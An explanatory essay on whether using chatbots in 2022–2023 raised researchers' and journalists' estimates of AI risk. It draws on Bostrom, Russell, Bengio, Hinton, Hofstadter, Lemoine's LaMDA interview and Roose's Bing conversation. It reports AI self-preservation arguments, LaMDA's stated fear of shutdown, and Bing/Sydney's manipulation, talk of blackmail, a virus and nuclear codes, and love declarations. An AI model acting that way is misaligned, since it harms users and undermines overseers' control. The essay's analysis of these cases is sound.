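# Did talking to chatbots change minds about AI risk? Vividness, fluency and anthropomorphism in 2022–2023

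## The claim, its parts and the events behind it

In 2022 and 2023, some AI researchers, journalists and officials reported that using a chatbot had made them take the dangers of artificial intelligence more seriously, in some cases after years of knowing the written arguments. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked on AI risk for the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in a 2023 essay that when a company releases a new model such as GPT-4, people play with it, and many who had worried little about an AI catastrophe become much more worried. Critics replied that people readily see minds in machines that produce fluent text, and that much of the alarm came from this old habit rather than from what the machines could do.

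A person's *credence* in a claim is how strongly they believe it, expressed as a probability. An *AI catastrophe estimate* is a person's stated probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. A person's worry may not match their estimate. Carlsmith, for example, thought the argument for AI risk was strong enough to take seriously for years before it felt real to him.

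### Language models and chatbots

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, repeatedly adjusting it to get better at guessing the next word. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a model "pre-trained to predict the next token in a document", where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A model with only this training is called a *base model*, and it is awkward to talk to. According to OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4, the base model may respond to a question in ways far from the user's intent, and users must word their prompts carefully to get it to answer questions at all.

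The chatbots of 2022–2023 were language models that their developers had trained further to hold a conversation. OpenAI (2022) explained at ChatGPT's release that human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from the model by quality. OpenAI used those rankings to build a second model that scores replies, and tuned the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

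A chatbot's conversational manner and its abilities come largely from different stages of training. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's capabilities seem to come mainly from the next-word stage, and that the later stage doesn't improve its exam results and lowers them unless the developers work to prevent it. Users can't easily tell manner from ability, because a long, confident reply is partly evidence of what the model can do and partly a product of what its trainers liked. OpenAI acknowledged at ChatGPT's launch that the chatbot was often wordy because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and that it sometimes wrote plausible-sounding answers that were wrong.

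### The written case before 2022

The argument that advanced AI might destroy humanity was published well before the public could chat with a capable model. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012), a philosopher then at Oxford, defended two premises on which much of the argument depends. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent machine could have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. Bostrom added that the thesis is a claim about what is possible, and leaves open how hard it would be to build a machine with a particular goal.

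The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that agents with very different final goals would still pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because those help achieve almost any final goal. The plainest example is self-preservation. An agent with a goal for the future can often do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so under a fairly wide range of conditions it has a reason to preserve itself, even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, since a later version of itself with different goals would not pursue the present ones.

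Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added a premise about power to these premises. According to a university outline of the argument, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a superintelligence, a system far beyond human level in virtually every area, would be able to take control of any resources on earth, including humans. Bostrom concludes that if machine intelligence rises rapidly to that level, the extinction of human civilisation is a plausible default outcome.

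Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, raised a related worry from inside the field. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) ranked his book *Human Compatible* (2019) beside *Superintelligence* as a cornerstone of the subject. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* summarises the argument. Engineers normally define an objective and build a machine to achieve it. Outside the laboratory, people seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would act to secure it by acquiring resources and defending itself against interference. Russell's remedy is a machine that starts out uncertain about what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence. He argues that such a machine has no incentive to stop people from switching it off. He also pointed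 to a present-day example, the algorithms that choose what social media users see, which optimise for clicks and, on his account, learn to make the users themselves more predictable.

None of these premises concerns conversation, and none requires a machine to be conscious or humanlike. Bostrom opened his paper with a warning against anthropomorphism, citing ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, as a "very dumb" system to which people ascribe intelligence. An evening with a chatbot is therefore relevant to only part of the written case. The user may learn something about how soon very capable machines could arrive, or how well developers control the ones they have, but very little about whether intelligence and final goals can vary independently.

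### From LaMDA to the warnings of spring 2023

The first public episode concerned LaMDA, Google's in-house system for building chatbots. On 11 June 2022, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) reported in the Washington Post that Blake Lemoine, who had signed up to test LaMDA for discriminatory or hateful speech, had come to believe it was sentient. Google had looked into the claim, rejected it and put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. On 13 June, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (Kahn, 2022) reported wide agreement among AI researchers that Lemoine was wrong. Google had fired him by 31 July, when *Google's AI chatbot* (Prater, 2022) reported his further complaint that the system was racist and biased.

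Lemoine's central claim was that LaMDA was sentient, not that it was dangerous. In his last message to colleagues before he lost access to his account, he described LaMDA as "a sweet kid" and asked them to take care of it. He seems to have felt protective of it.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, according to the date on a notice of the release from the software company Weights & Biases, *ChatGPT, OpenAI's Newest AI Model, Engages In Intelligent Dialogue*. The public had only been able to read about LaMDA, but anyone could try ChatGPT for free.

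On 7 February 2023 Microsoft (2023) launched a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot. By the end of the month the chatbot had produced text that Carlsmith described as "deception and manipulation and blackmail". He did not think this was the kind of behaviour most worth worrying about, but said it hardly seemed like good news.

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. The company reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. It also said that the difference between the two models "can be subtle" in casual conversation and appears once a task is complex enough. This is some evidence against the idea that people learned most about AI by talking to it. Someone who only chatted casually with GPT-4 may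 have learned less about what had improved than someone who read the exam results, though this may not hold for users who set it hard problems.

Public warnings soon followed. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the day he and others signed. The letter referred to "ever more powerful digital minds", the sort of language critics objected to. Its notes nonetheless cite a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, among the best known of those critics, and her colleagues, along with Bostrom and Russell.

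On 1 May, Fortune (2023) relayed an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, spoke about leaving Google and regretting his life's work. The reason, according to Fortune, was that bad actors might misuse AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement, published on 30 May, that called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

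The signatures alone can't show that chatbots caused the alarm that followed them. A signature shows that someone endorsed a sentence in May 2023, but not whether they had already believed it for years. Russell, for example, signed, but he had published his own version of the argument four years earlier.

The timing is also little help in separating the effect of talking to a chatbot from the effect of the news. OpenAI announced GPT-4 eleven weeks before the extinction statement. A person who became more worried in those weeks could easily have tried a chatbot, read about the bar exam and heard that Hinton had left Google in the same month. Carlsmith counts experts signing letters and quitting their jobs as evidence in its own right for anyone who had not expected them to.

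### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that talking to chatbots changed minds about AI risk can carry three different claims.

- The causal claim is that conversation moved people more than reading had. It is about psychology and recent history, and one could test it with surveys or experiments without knowing anything about how dangerous AI is.
- The reasoning claim is about whether the movement was an error or a correction. It would be an error if people took a fluent reply as proof of abilities or motives that the model lacked. It would be a correction if they had learned something they had no reason to expect, or had finally given proper weight to evidence they already had.
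- The claim about the world is that the estimates people ended up with are too high, or that they are about right, given everything there is to know about AI. How anyone arrived at them doesn't enter into it.

One part of the claim can be true when the others are false, as an invented example shows. Dana, an engineer, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% in early 2022 and at 10% in the summer of 2023. A critic who accepts the whole claim would say that a chatbot moved her more than reading had, that the move was an error, and that 10% is too high. In each of the three possible histories that follow, the critic is right about only one of these points.

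- Dana read both books in 2020 and stayed at 1%. In March 2023 she gave GPT-4 a programming task that she had sincerely expected no machine to manage before 2040, and GPT-4 completed it. Her low estimate had rested on that expectation, so she was right to revise it, and 10% is about right. Only the causal claim is true.
- Dana never used a chatbot. She went to 10% after reading a report in which she mistook a forecast of job losses for a forecast of extinction. By luck, 10% is about right. Her reasoning was bad, and the critic is wrong about everything else.
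- Dana never used a chatbot, and she went to 10% because of a careful-looking experiment by researchers she had every reason to trust. The researchers had faked their data. She reasoned well from what she had, no conversation was involved, and 10% is too high.

The claims are still related in practice. Most people cannot assess the technical arguments, so they rely on what experts believe. If many experts had raised their estimates through faulty reasoning, outsiders would have less reason to defer to those estimates, even though the estimates could still be correct.

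### Terms for the psychology

Several ideas from psychology and computing recur in explanations of why a conversation might move someone.

- *Availability* is the tendency to judge events more likely when examples come easily to mind. A person who has just watched news footage of a plane crash may overrate the danger of flying.
- *Vividness* is the concreteness and emotional force of information, as distinct from how much it proves. When Carlsmith thought about nuclear war he pictured flames and charred cities, and when he thought about AI risk he got no further than "nano-bots", which he could not really picture. That contrast is no guide to which of the two is likelier.
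- *Processing fluency* is the ease with which a person takes in information. It can affect how true a statement seems and how intelligent its author seems, so smooth prose may earn a chatbot more credit than its content deserves.
- *Anthropomorphism* means ascribing human traits to something that is not human. Bostrom's example is the customer who remarks that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about the hot chocolate.
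- *Mind attribution* is the judgement that something has mental capacities. Psychologists usually divide these into agency (thinking, planning, acting) and experience (feeling). Lemoine attributed experience to LaMDA, while Bostrom's argument needs only agency.
- The *ELIZA effect* is the reading of more understanding or feeling into a program's words than the program has. The name comes from the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT. Axios' *ChatGPT's edge* treats the effect as one source of the commercial excitement about chatbots, so it can feed enthusiasm as well as fear.

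The term "mind attribution" leaves open whether the attribution is correct, while "ELIZA effect" implies that it is mistaken. A critic who explains the new worry as the ELIZA effect has therefore taken a side on the reasoning claim, and needs separate evidence that the people in question credited the machines with more than they had.

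## What researchers said had changed their minds

Three researchers explained in 2023 why AI had begun to frighten them. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and had done much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind the chatbots of the period. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had long criticised that technology in public.

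People can become more worried about AI because they come to expect human-level AI sooner, lose confidence that anyone could control it, or start to react emotionally to a view they already held. The three men differ in which of these changes they went through and in how much a chatbot had to do with it.

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio's account is the most relevant for comparing reading with experience, because he had read the argument years before he used a chatbot. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls evaluating a preprint of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He writes that he understood Russell's case intellectually but "had not fully digested" what it meant for him and his career. He still believed that AI research was good for science and society on balance, provided governments made some adjustments, such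 as banning lethal autonomous weapons. He thought existential risk deserved attention but would become relevant only in a distant future.

Bengio had encountered the idea before Russell's book, too. The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed him in the autumn of 2023 for Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. Bengio says there that David Krueger, a master's student he had supervised, was already very concerned about these questions roughly a decade earlier, but Bengio didn't pay much attention.

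He had reasons for setting the matter aside. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent compared with people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. Since AI that far off would probably work quite differently from current methods, designing safety mechanisms for it in advance seemed difficult. All of these reasons depended on his belief that human-level AI was far off, so he was likely to abandon them together if he gave up that belief.

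When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found cases where it produced incoherent text and took them as a sign that it was still far from deliberate reasoning, which he calls system 2 abilities. Within a month or two he had grown more and more impressed. He concluded that the best systems had for the most part mastered language and were essentially passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that a judge can't tell it from a person. He hadn't expected this. Then GPT-4 arrived and was visibly better at reasoning, although he thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and mostly used more computing power, longer training or better data.

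This last point seems to have been a major reason Bengio changed his mind. He had argued in his own papers that neural networks lacked some ingredient necessary for deliberate reasoning. Forecasters who think a new idea is needed have to allow time for someone to have it, and they allow too much if scale alone is closing the gap. Bengio had also spent more than two years on a new training method that he thought might close the remaining gap, so his new estimate was based partly on knowledge of his own research that a chatbot couldn't have given him. He now put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence.

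His earlier estimate is less clear. His essay gives it as decades to centuries, but he agreed when Lovely described it as 20 to 100 years. A move from 20–100 years to 5–20 is large, but much smaller than a move from centuries.

Bengio's way of testing also bears on the charge that chatbot users fell for an illusion. Someone taken in by fluent text would presumably be most impressed at the start and less so after some probing. Bengio grew more impressed as he probed, and others seem to have done the same. In a radio programme, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, the New Yorker editor Joshua Rothman said many people who work in AI had told him that one notices the mistakes first and grows more impressed with time. This doesn't rule out an illusion, as long exposure might produce one of its own. Bengio himself was careful to write that ChatGPT could in most cases produce "the appearance of reasoning".

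In the Lovely interview, Bengio says Russell's book had made him see that controlling a very capable machine is "not so easy". When his timeline changed, he says, it was like "one plus one equals two": nobody knows how to make such a machine safe, and it may come in five years.

Expecting human-level AI sooner can greatly raise a person's estimate of the risk, even if their view of whether it can be controlled stays the same. Suppose, for example, that a person gives a 10% chance to human-level AI within 20 years, and a 20% chance to a catastrophe if it comes. Their estimate for a catastrophe by that route within 20 years is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. If they raise the first figure to 90% and leave the second alone, the estimate becomes 18%. But if the estimate has no deadline, a person who always expected human-level AI eventually has no reason to raise it just because they now expect the technology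 sooner, unless the earlier date leaves too little time to solve the control problem. Bengio also makes this connection, remarking that more years would give more time to find solutions.

His concern kept growing through the winter and spring of 2023, partly through reading and reflection. He realised that language models contained a great deal of knowledge about people and society that bad actors could exploit, and that anyone could cheaply turn a harmless model into a malicious one. He saw from AutoGPT, a program that turned a chatbot into an agent acting on the internet, how easily a system that converses could be made to act. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Later still, he told Lovely, he realised that solving this wouldn't be enough, because someone could still deliberately build an unsafe system, and a small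 minority of people want machines with interests of their own.

Bengio read about AI risk both before and after he used a chatbot. By his account, chatbots changed his mind about when AI would become dangerous, but most of his beliefs about why it would be dangerous came from books, papers and his own thinking. The later reading affected him in a way the earlier reading had not, and using ChatGPT may well be the reason. Carlsmith reports a similar delay between accepting the argument and feeling its force.

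Bengio offers a psychological explanation too, though mostly for his earlier calm. He writes that researchers want to see their work as good and will dismiss the idea that it could be greatly destructive. He told Lovely that he, like many people, hadn't really wanted to look in uncomfortable places. He also says that cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking. Such explanations apply to his earlier calm as well as to his later worry, though whether his inference holds up in light of them is a separate question.

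### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton gave far more interviews than Bengio, and his explanation of what changed his mind varies from one to the next, but his account of what he believed earlier is fairly consistent. In Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he says he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off and that worrying about it could wait. On WNYC he called himself a latecomer to the risks. He had also assumed that the brain worked better than artificial networks, and that the networks would improve as they became more like it.

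When Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, asked Hinton what had changed, he said that PaLM, a large language model inside Google, could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he said, and he concluded that this might be a much better form of intelligence than ours. He later said, in a podcast excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, that explaining jokes had always been his criterion for whether a machine really understands, because a person has to understand quite a lot to do it. If he did choose this test in advance, it is better protection than an impression formed in the moment against mistaking fluency for understanding. A sceptic could still object that a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing might pass the test in a different way than a person would.

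Hinton gave a different answer when he was asked much the same question in September 2023. According to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, he said his change of mind began with an attempt to cut the energy that AI consumes. The brain runs on about 12 watts, while ChatGPT by one estimate used a gigawatt-hour of electricity a day. Hinton tried to build AI that worked more like a brain. It used less power, but it learned less well and could pass on what it had learned only slowly, the way a human teacher does. He came to think that conventional digital systems had an advantage he had overlooked.

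The advantage comes from copying. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Developers can run thousands of identical copies of a network, give each copy different data, and let each one work out how its weights should change. They then average the proposed changes and apply the average to every copy. If one copy's data favours raising a certain weight by 0.4 and another's favours lowering it by 0.2, both raise it by 0.1. Each copy now reflects data it has never seen. With N copies, the rule for any weight w is:

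new w = w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δw_N) / N

where Δw₁ is the change that the first copy proposes, and so on.

People can't share what they know by copying connection strengths, because no two brains have the same wiring. Hinton told Rothman that a list of the connection strengths in Rothman's brain would do him no good. People have to use language instead. Bengio, who credits Hinton with this argument, puts the rate of speech at 39 bits a second. At that rate, conveying a single gigabyte would take about six and a half years of continuous talking. In Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*, Hinton says that machines can share gigabytes at once.

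In the abstract for a talk at MIT, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) gave this as the reason chatbots like GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He added that digital machines can also use backpropagation, which works out how to change each weight to reduce the network's errors and scales much better than any procedure yet found for analogue, brain-like hardware. From these two points he inferred that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

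Talking to a chatbot would not reveal any of this. It wasn't new in 2023 either. Engineers had for years trained large networks on many machines at once and averaged the results, and Hinton knew the technique as well as anyone. He seems to have changed his view of this routine engineering method and begun to see it as an advantage machines have over brains.

#### How much each reason explains

Hinton never quantifies how much each influence mattered. At the University of Toronto event that Information Age covered, he named both the joke and the sharing of knowledge as turning points, and in the podcast he called his change of mind "a combination of two things", one of which was the jokes. The dates help a little to separate the two. He says the chatbots that impressed him with jokes were particularly those Google had made before OpenAI's, so at least some of them predate ChatGPT's release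 in November 2022. Yet he told Toronto Life that he had still believed in the brain's superiority "last year", meaning 2022. In a transcript from The Singju Post, he says he became really nervous at the beginning of 2023 at the idea that digital intelligence might simply be better than the analogue kind.

If those dates are roughly right, the jokes didn't overturn his view of the brain by themselves. It is plausible that the jokes convinced him that language models understand what they process, and that his research then convinced him that such models would overtake people. The second belief is closer to his fear. On WNYC he said the machines' ability to share knowledge was what made him feel he had to speak out. Time also reports a worry about scale: at the rate companies were enlarging their models, AI systems could have 100 trillion connections, roughly as many as a human brain, in less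 than five years.

ChatGPT itself probably came late in Hinton's change of mind. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, writes that the more Hinton used it, the more uneasy he got. In one example, Fox News had asked Hinton for an interview about AI, and he drafted the reply "Fox News is an oxy moron". On a whim, he asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It first answered that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. After he pointed out the space before "moron", it suggested that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Hinton was astonished, although he'd had to give it a hint. The interview request suggests that he was already known for his views on AI, in which case the exchange deepened a worry he already had.

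The belief that machines will be smarter than people needs a further argument to support the belief that they will destroy humanity. Hinton uses a version of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that people will let AI systems set their own subgoals, because that makes the systems effective, and that one of those subgoals will be to get more control. He illustrated this for Lazarus with the example of a baby who keeps dropping a spoon so that his mother will pick it up. Neither the jokes nor the research on hardware directly supports this argument.

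His estimate is also weak evidence of how far PaLM had moved him. When Lazarus pressed him for a probability that AI would kill billions of people, Hinton said he didn't want to give a number, then offered what he called a very sloppy summary of Pascal: with two alternatives and very little understanding of what is going on, one should say 50%. That rule would give 50% for any badly understood question with two answers. He was more definite about timing, but less confident than Bengio. In the Nobel interview he gave a 50% chance of AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, then joked that it was now between 4 and 19 because he had made that guess a year earlier.

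### Douglas Hofstadter

Hofstadter's change looks the most dramatic of the three, and it is the hardest to assign a date to. In a podcast interview published online on 29 June 2023, he said he had learned around 1960 how rigid computers were, when the slightest typing error ruined a program. He believed that machines could match human intelligence in principle, but expected it to take hundreds of years. Then a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess, others mastered Go, and programs began to translate, give sensible answers to hard questions and write poetry. He said he had no sense of an "I" behind the automated voice at a pharmacy, but with systems like GPT-4 it felt as if there was something more that merited the word.

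Douglas Hofstadter was terrified, and thought about AI risk practically every day. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) quotes him as saying that part of him thought AI would eclipse people in 5 years, part of him thought 20, and part of him had no idea.

One of Hofstadter's reasons came from his theory of the self, which he had built around loops in which a system represents and acts on itself. The networks inside language models are feed-forward, meaning that signals pass through them in only one direction, and he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of one. When it seemed to, he suspected that he had been naive and that the human mind was less deep than he had supposed. His surprise may have been somewhat overdone, because a language model produces text one token at a time and each new token becomes part of the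 input for the next, which forms a kind of loop around the one-way network.

He changed his view of how soon machines would surpass people and of how special people are. His estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is less clear. He said it was conceivable, but not clear, that AI systems would destroy humanity. Most of his distress was that human beings would become a very small phenomenon compared with their machines, and that they might almost deserve it. Someone could feel the same distress and still think extinction unlikely.

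By 9 July, The Decoder had reported on an essay in The Atlantic in which Hofstadter took a very different tone. GPT-4 had produced a text in his voice explaining why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He called the text "a travesty from top to bottom". He was baffled that so many insightful people, including friends of his, wanted to let opaque systems do intellectual work for them. He wrote that the systems had never experienced the world outside text, and that treating them as reliable authorities was a deep mistake that could undermine truth itself.

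The two statements are more compatible than they seem. In the interview he had already said that the systems made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people yet, and a person can think a machine writes badly today while dreading what it will do in ten years. He also spoke about his fears to the New York Times columnist David Brooks, whose column appeared on 13 July, so the essay was probably not a retraction. The statements still conflict over whether the systems have a self, since it is hard to see how something that merits the word "I" could also be, in the essay's words, "chatting randomly away at dazzling speed". The circumstances may account for some of the difference. The interview covered decades of progress, while for the essay he examined a single text about himself, the subject he knows best. He had also written about the ELIZA effect in 1995, so he was well prepared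 to distrust such texts.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning who publicised the interview, reports that Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, and traces his fears back to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a long-standing colleague, recorded some of his private remarks in a 2019 book. On this evidence, GPT-4 did not create Hofstadter's fear. Gwern thinks ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the last straws, which is possible, but the interview alone would suggest a far more sudden change than the one that took place. Hofstadter had evidently been sceptical in public and alarmed in private for years, so anyone relying only on his published opinions would have dated the change to the wrong decade.

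### The limits of these reports

People are often wrong about what caused their own judgements. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, is the classic statement of this. In one of their studies, passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a judgement by picking a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, rather than by remembering how they made it. The explanation is right when the true cause happens to be obvious and plausible, but people can't tell by introspection whether it is right.

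Hinton holds a similar view. He told Rothman that a writer can make up a story afterwards about how they chose the next word, and that this story probably has "some element of truth" but is definitely incomplete.

A machine's grasp of jokes is the sort of reason a computer scientist would be expected to give for changing his mind. He would be much less likely to mention the confident tone of the replies, or the number of friends who were getting nervous at the same time, even if these had mattered more. Colleagues certainly had some influence on one another. Bengio cites a talk that Hinton gave at Cambridge in May 2023, and Hinton told Lazarus that he regularly spoke to his former student Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who was "quite concerned". The accounts are therefore weak evidence that talking to chatbots moved people more than reading did. They are more useful for judging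 the researchers' reasoning. Readers can examine Bengio's argument from GPT-4 to a shorter timeline, and its quality doesn't depend on whether it was what changed his mind.

Press reports can also mislead. The BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never said that. Fortune wrote in May 2023 that Hinton was having "serious second thoughts" about what his work had produced. That week he told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets," though he acknowledged that the decision to work on AI may have turned out to be unfortunate.

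These three men became known for changing their minds, which makes them a poor sample of those who tried a chatbot. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told Toronto Life that people take notice when someone changes sides because it happens so rarely. Hinton received more than a thousand interview requests within months. Researchers who used the same systems and stayed calm were less newsworthy. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, shared the stage with Hinton at the Toronto event and called his warnings of extinction "an interesting thought experiment". Her own anxiety about AI began in 2018, over the political targeting of Facebook users. Mitchell had listened to Hofstadter's fears for years without adopting them. Bengio guessed, with a laugh, that the share of machine-learning researchers who paid attention to existential risk had risen from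 about 0.1% to perhaps 5%. By that guess, most of the field still wasn't paying attention to the question, despite having easy access to the same chatbots.

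## What engineers, journalists and officials reported

Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter could compare a chatbot's replies with decades of their own research. Others who described unsettling encounters with chatbots had less to compare them with, and they didn't all change their minds about the same thing. Blake Lemoine came to believe that a chatbot had a mind. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, became afraid of the technology even though he was sure the chatbot he talked to had no mind. Neither man's account includes an estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, so neither can show whether talking to a chatbot raises such estimates.

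### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Lemoine formed his belief while testing LaMDA for Google's Responsible AI group, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, an article from the online school DeepLearning.AI. LaMDA drafted several replies to each message, scored them and returned the highest-scoring one. Google had based the scoring largely on people's ratings of whether replies were sensible, specific and interesting. A reply can be all three and still accept a false premise or make an untrue claim about LaMDA's feelings.

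In June 2022 Lemoine, in *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, published a long interview that he and an unnamed colleague had conducted with LaMDA. The questions often assumed that LaMDA was sentient. Near the start Lemoine wrote that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. The reply was "Absolutely", followed by a claim to be a person. His colleague then asked about the nature of its consciousness. Later Lemoine told LaMDA that the purpose of the conversation was to convince more engineers that it was a person.

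LaMDA's replies about loneliness closely followed Lemoine's questions, even though they contradicted each other. When he asked whether LaMDA got lonely, the reply was that it sometimes went days without talking to anyone. He then asked for feelings that LaMDA had and humans did not, and the reply was that it had never experienced loneliness as people do, because it didn't go through days of separation. Lemoine had first invited a similarity to people and then asked for a difference.

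Lemoine raised his doubts with LaMDA itself. He asked whether he might just be projecting or anthropomorphising, and pointed out that LaMDA sometimes claimed to have done things it couldn't have done, such as being in a classroom. But a program trained on human writing would probably produce the same reassurances whether it felt anything or not. LaMDA replied at one point that its code contained variables for keeping track of its emotions. Lemoine answered that the code was mostly a neural network with billions of weights, and that nobody yet knew how to find feelings in it. Being able to look for them there might have given him evidence that didn't depend on LaMDA's word.

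The interview also reads more smoothly than the original conversations would have. In an internal version of the document, Lemoine says he and his colleague combined nine conversations from two days in March 2022, cut them for length and sometimes changed the order of the exchanges. They edited some of their own prompts but kept LaMDA's wording, apart from joining some replies together. They edited the question about people at Google knowing that LaMDA was sentient, so the original may have been either more or less leading. The two replies about loneliness may come from different sessions.

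He adds that the characters LaMDA adopted could vary from one conversation to the next, so anyone who reads only the interview sees a more consistent character than the interviewers did. Readers still disagreed about the interview. Ivakhiv (2022), in *Sentience, LaMDA-style*, a post on a University of Vermont blog, thought it would make pretty good science fiction, while ZDNet's *Sentient?*, based on the same transcript, described LaMDA as feeling like a typical chatbot.

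A fairer test would be to question the same system without assuming that it was a person. Nitasha Tiku, who broke the story in the Washington Post, came close to doing this. When she asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it replied that it thought of itself as an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine told her that she had never treated it like a person, so it had thought she wanted it to be a robot. This weakens his case, because the same explanation would also account for LaMDA claiming to be a person when he asked.

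Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, told the press that ethicists and technologists at the company had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and that the evidence did not support them. He said LaMDA tends to go along with leading questions. If someone asks such a system what it is like to be an ice-cream dinosaur, it can produce text about melting and roaring. When Google fired Lemoine in July, it called his claim wholly unfounded.

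Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, suggest that Lemoine's questions may have confirmed what he already believed. They compare his situation to an experiment in which people walked through a virtual forest looking for other beings. There were none, but the experimenters told them the chance of meeting one was either 5% or 95%. People reported more beings when the forest was misty than when it was clear, but what they had been told to expect mattered more than the mist. The comparison probably understates Lemoine's difficulty, because LaMDA's replies changed with his questions, while the forest stayed the same whatever people expected.

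One of LaMDA's replies in the interview was that it had a very deep fear of being turned off, which would be exactly like death. This might have alarmed a reader of Bostrom's argument about self-preservation, although a sentence about fear is poor evidence of what a system would do to stay switched on. Lemoine responded with sympathy, and later in the interview promised to do everything he could to make sure others treated LaMDA well. Critics later cited him as an example of how fluent text can affect a user, but he is a weak example of a chatbot making someone afraid of AI, because he worried about LaMDA's welfare rather than any danger it posed.

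### Kevin Roose and Bing

On the evening of 14 February 2023, Roose spent two hours talking to the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing. The week before, he had written that the new Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. Two days after the conversation, he wrote in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) that the system was not ready for human contact, or that people were perhaps not ready for it.

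The Times also published the transcript, which shows how the conversation got there. Roose's first fourteen messages were mild. He asked about the chatbot's code name, its rules and what it would like to look at if it could see one image. His fifteenth introduced Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, where a person's hidden and darkest desires lie. The reply was that a chat mode probably had nothing to hide, but that maybe it did have a shadow self. Roose then suggested that such a self might wish to see images or change its rules, and asked the chatbot to be as unfiltered as possible. The response began with a warning that this was just an experiment, followed by a list of wishes that included being free, powerful and alive. The list also included seeing images and changing its rules, which Roose had just suggested.

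Roose kept asking questions, and the chatbot's replies became darker. When he asked what it would do if it could take any action, however extreme, it described engineering a deadly virus and persuading an engineer to hand over nuclear access codes. Microsoft's safety filter seems to have deleted that message just after it appeared.

About an hour in, the chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it, and that it loved Roose. For much of the next hour it kept returning to the subject whatever he tried, at times claiming that he and his wife did not love each other. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice and links, and then more declarations of love.

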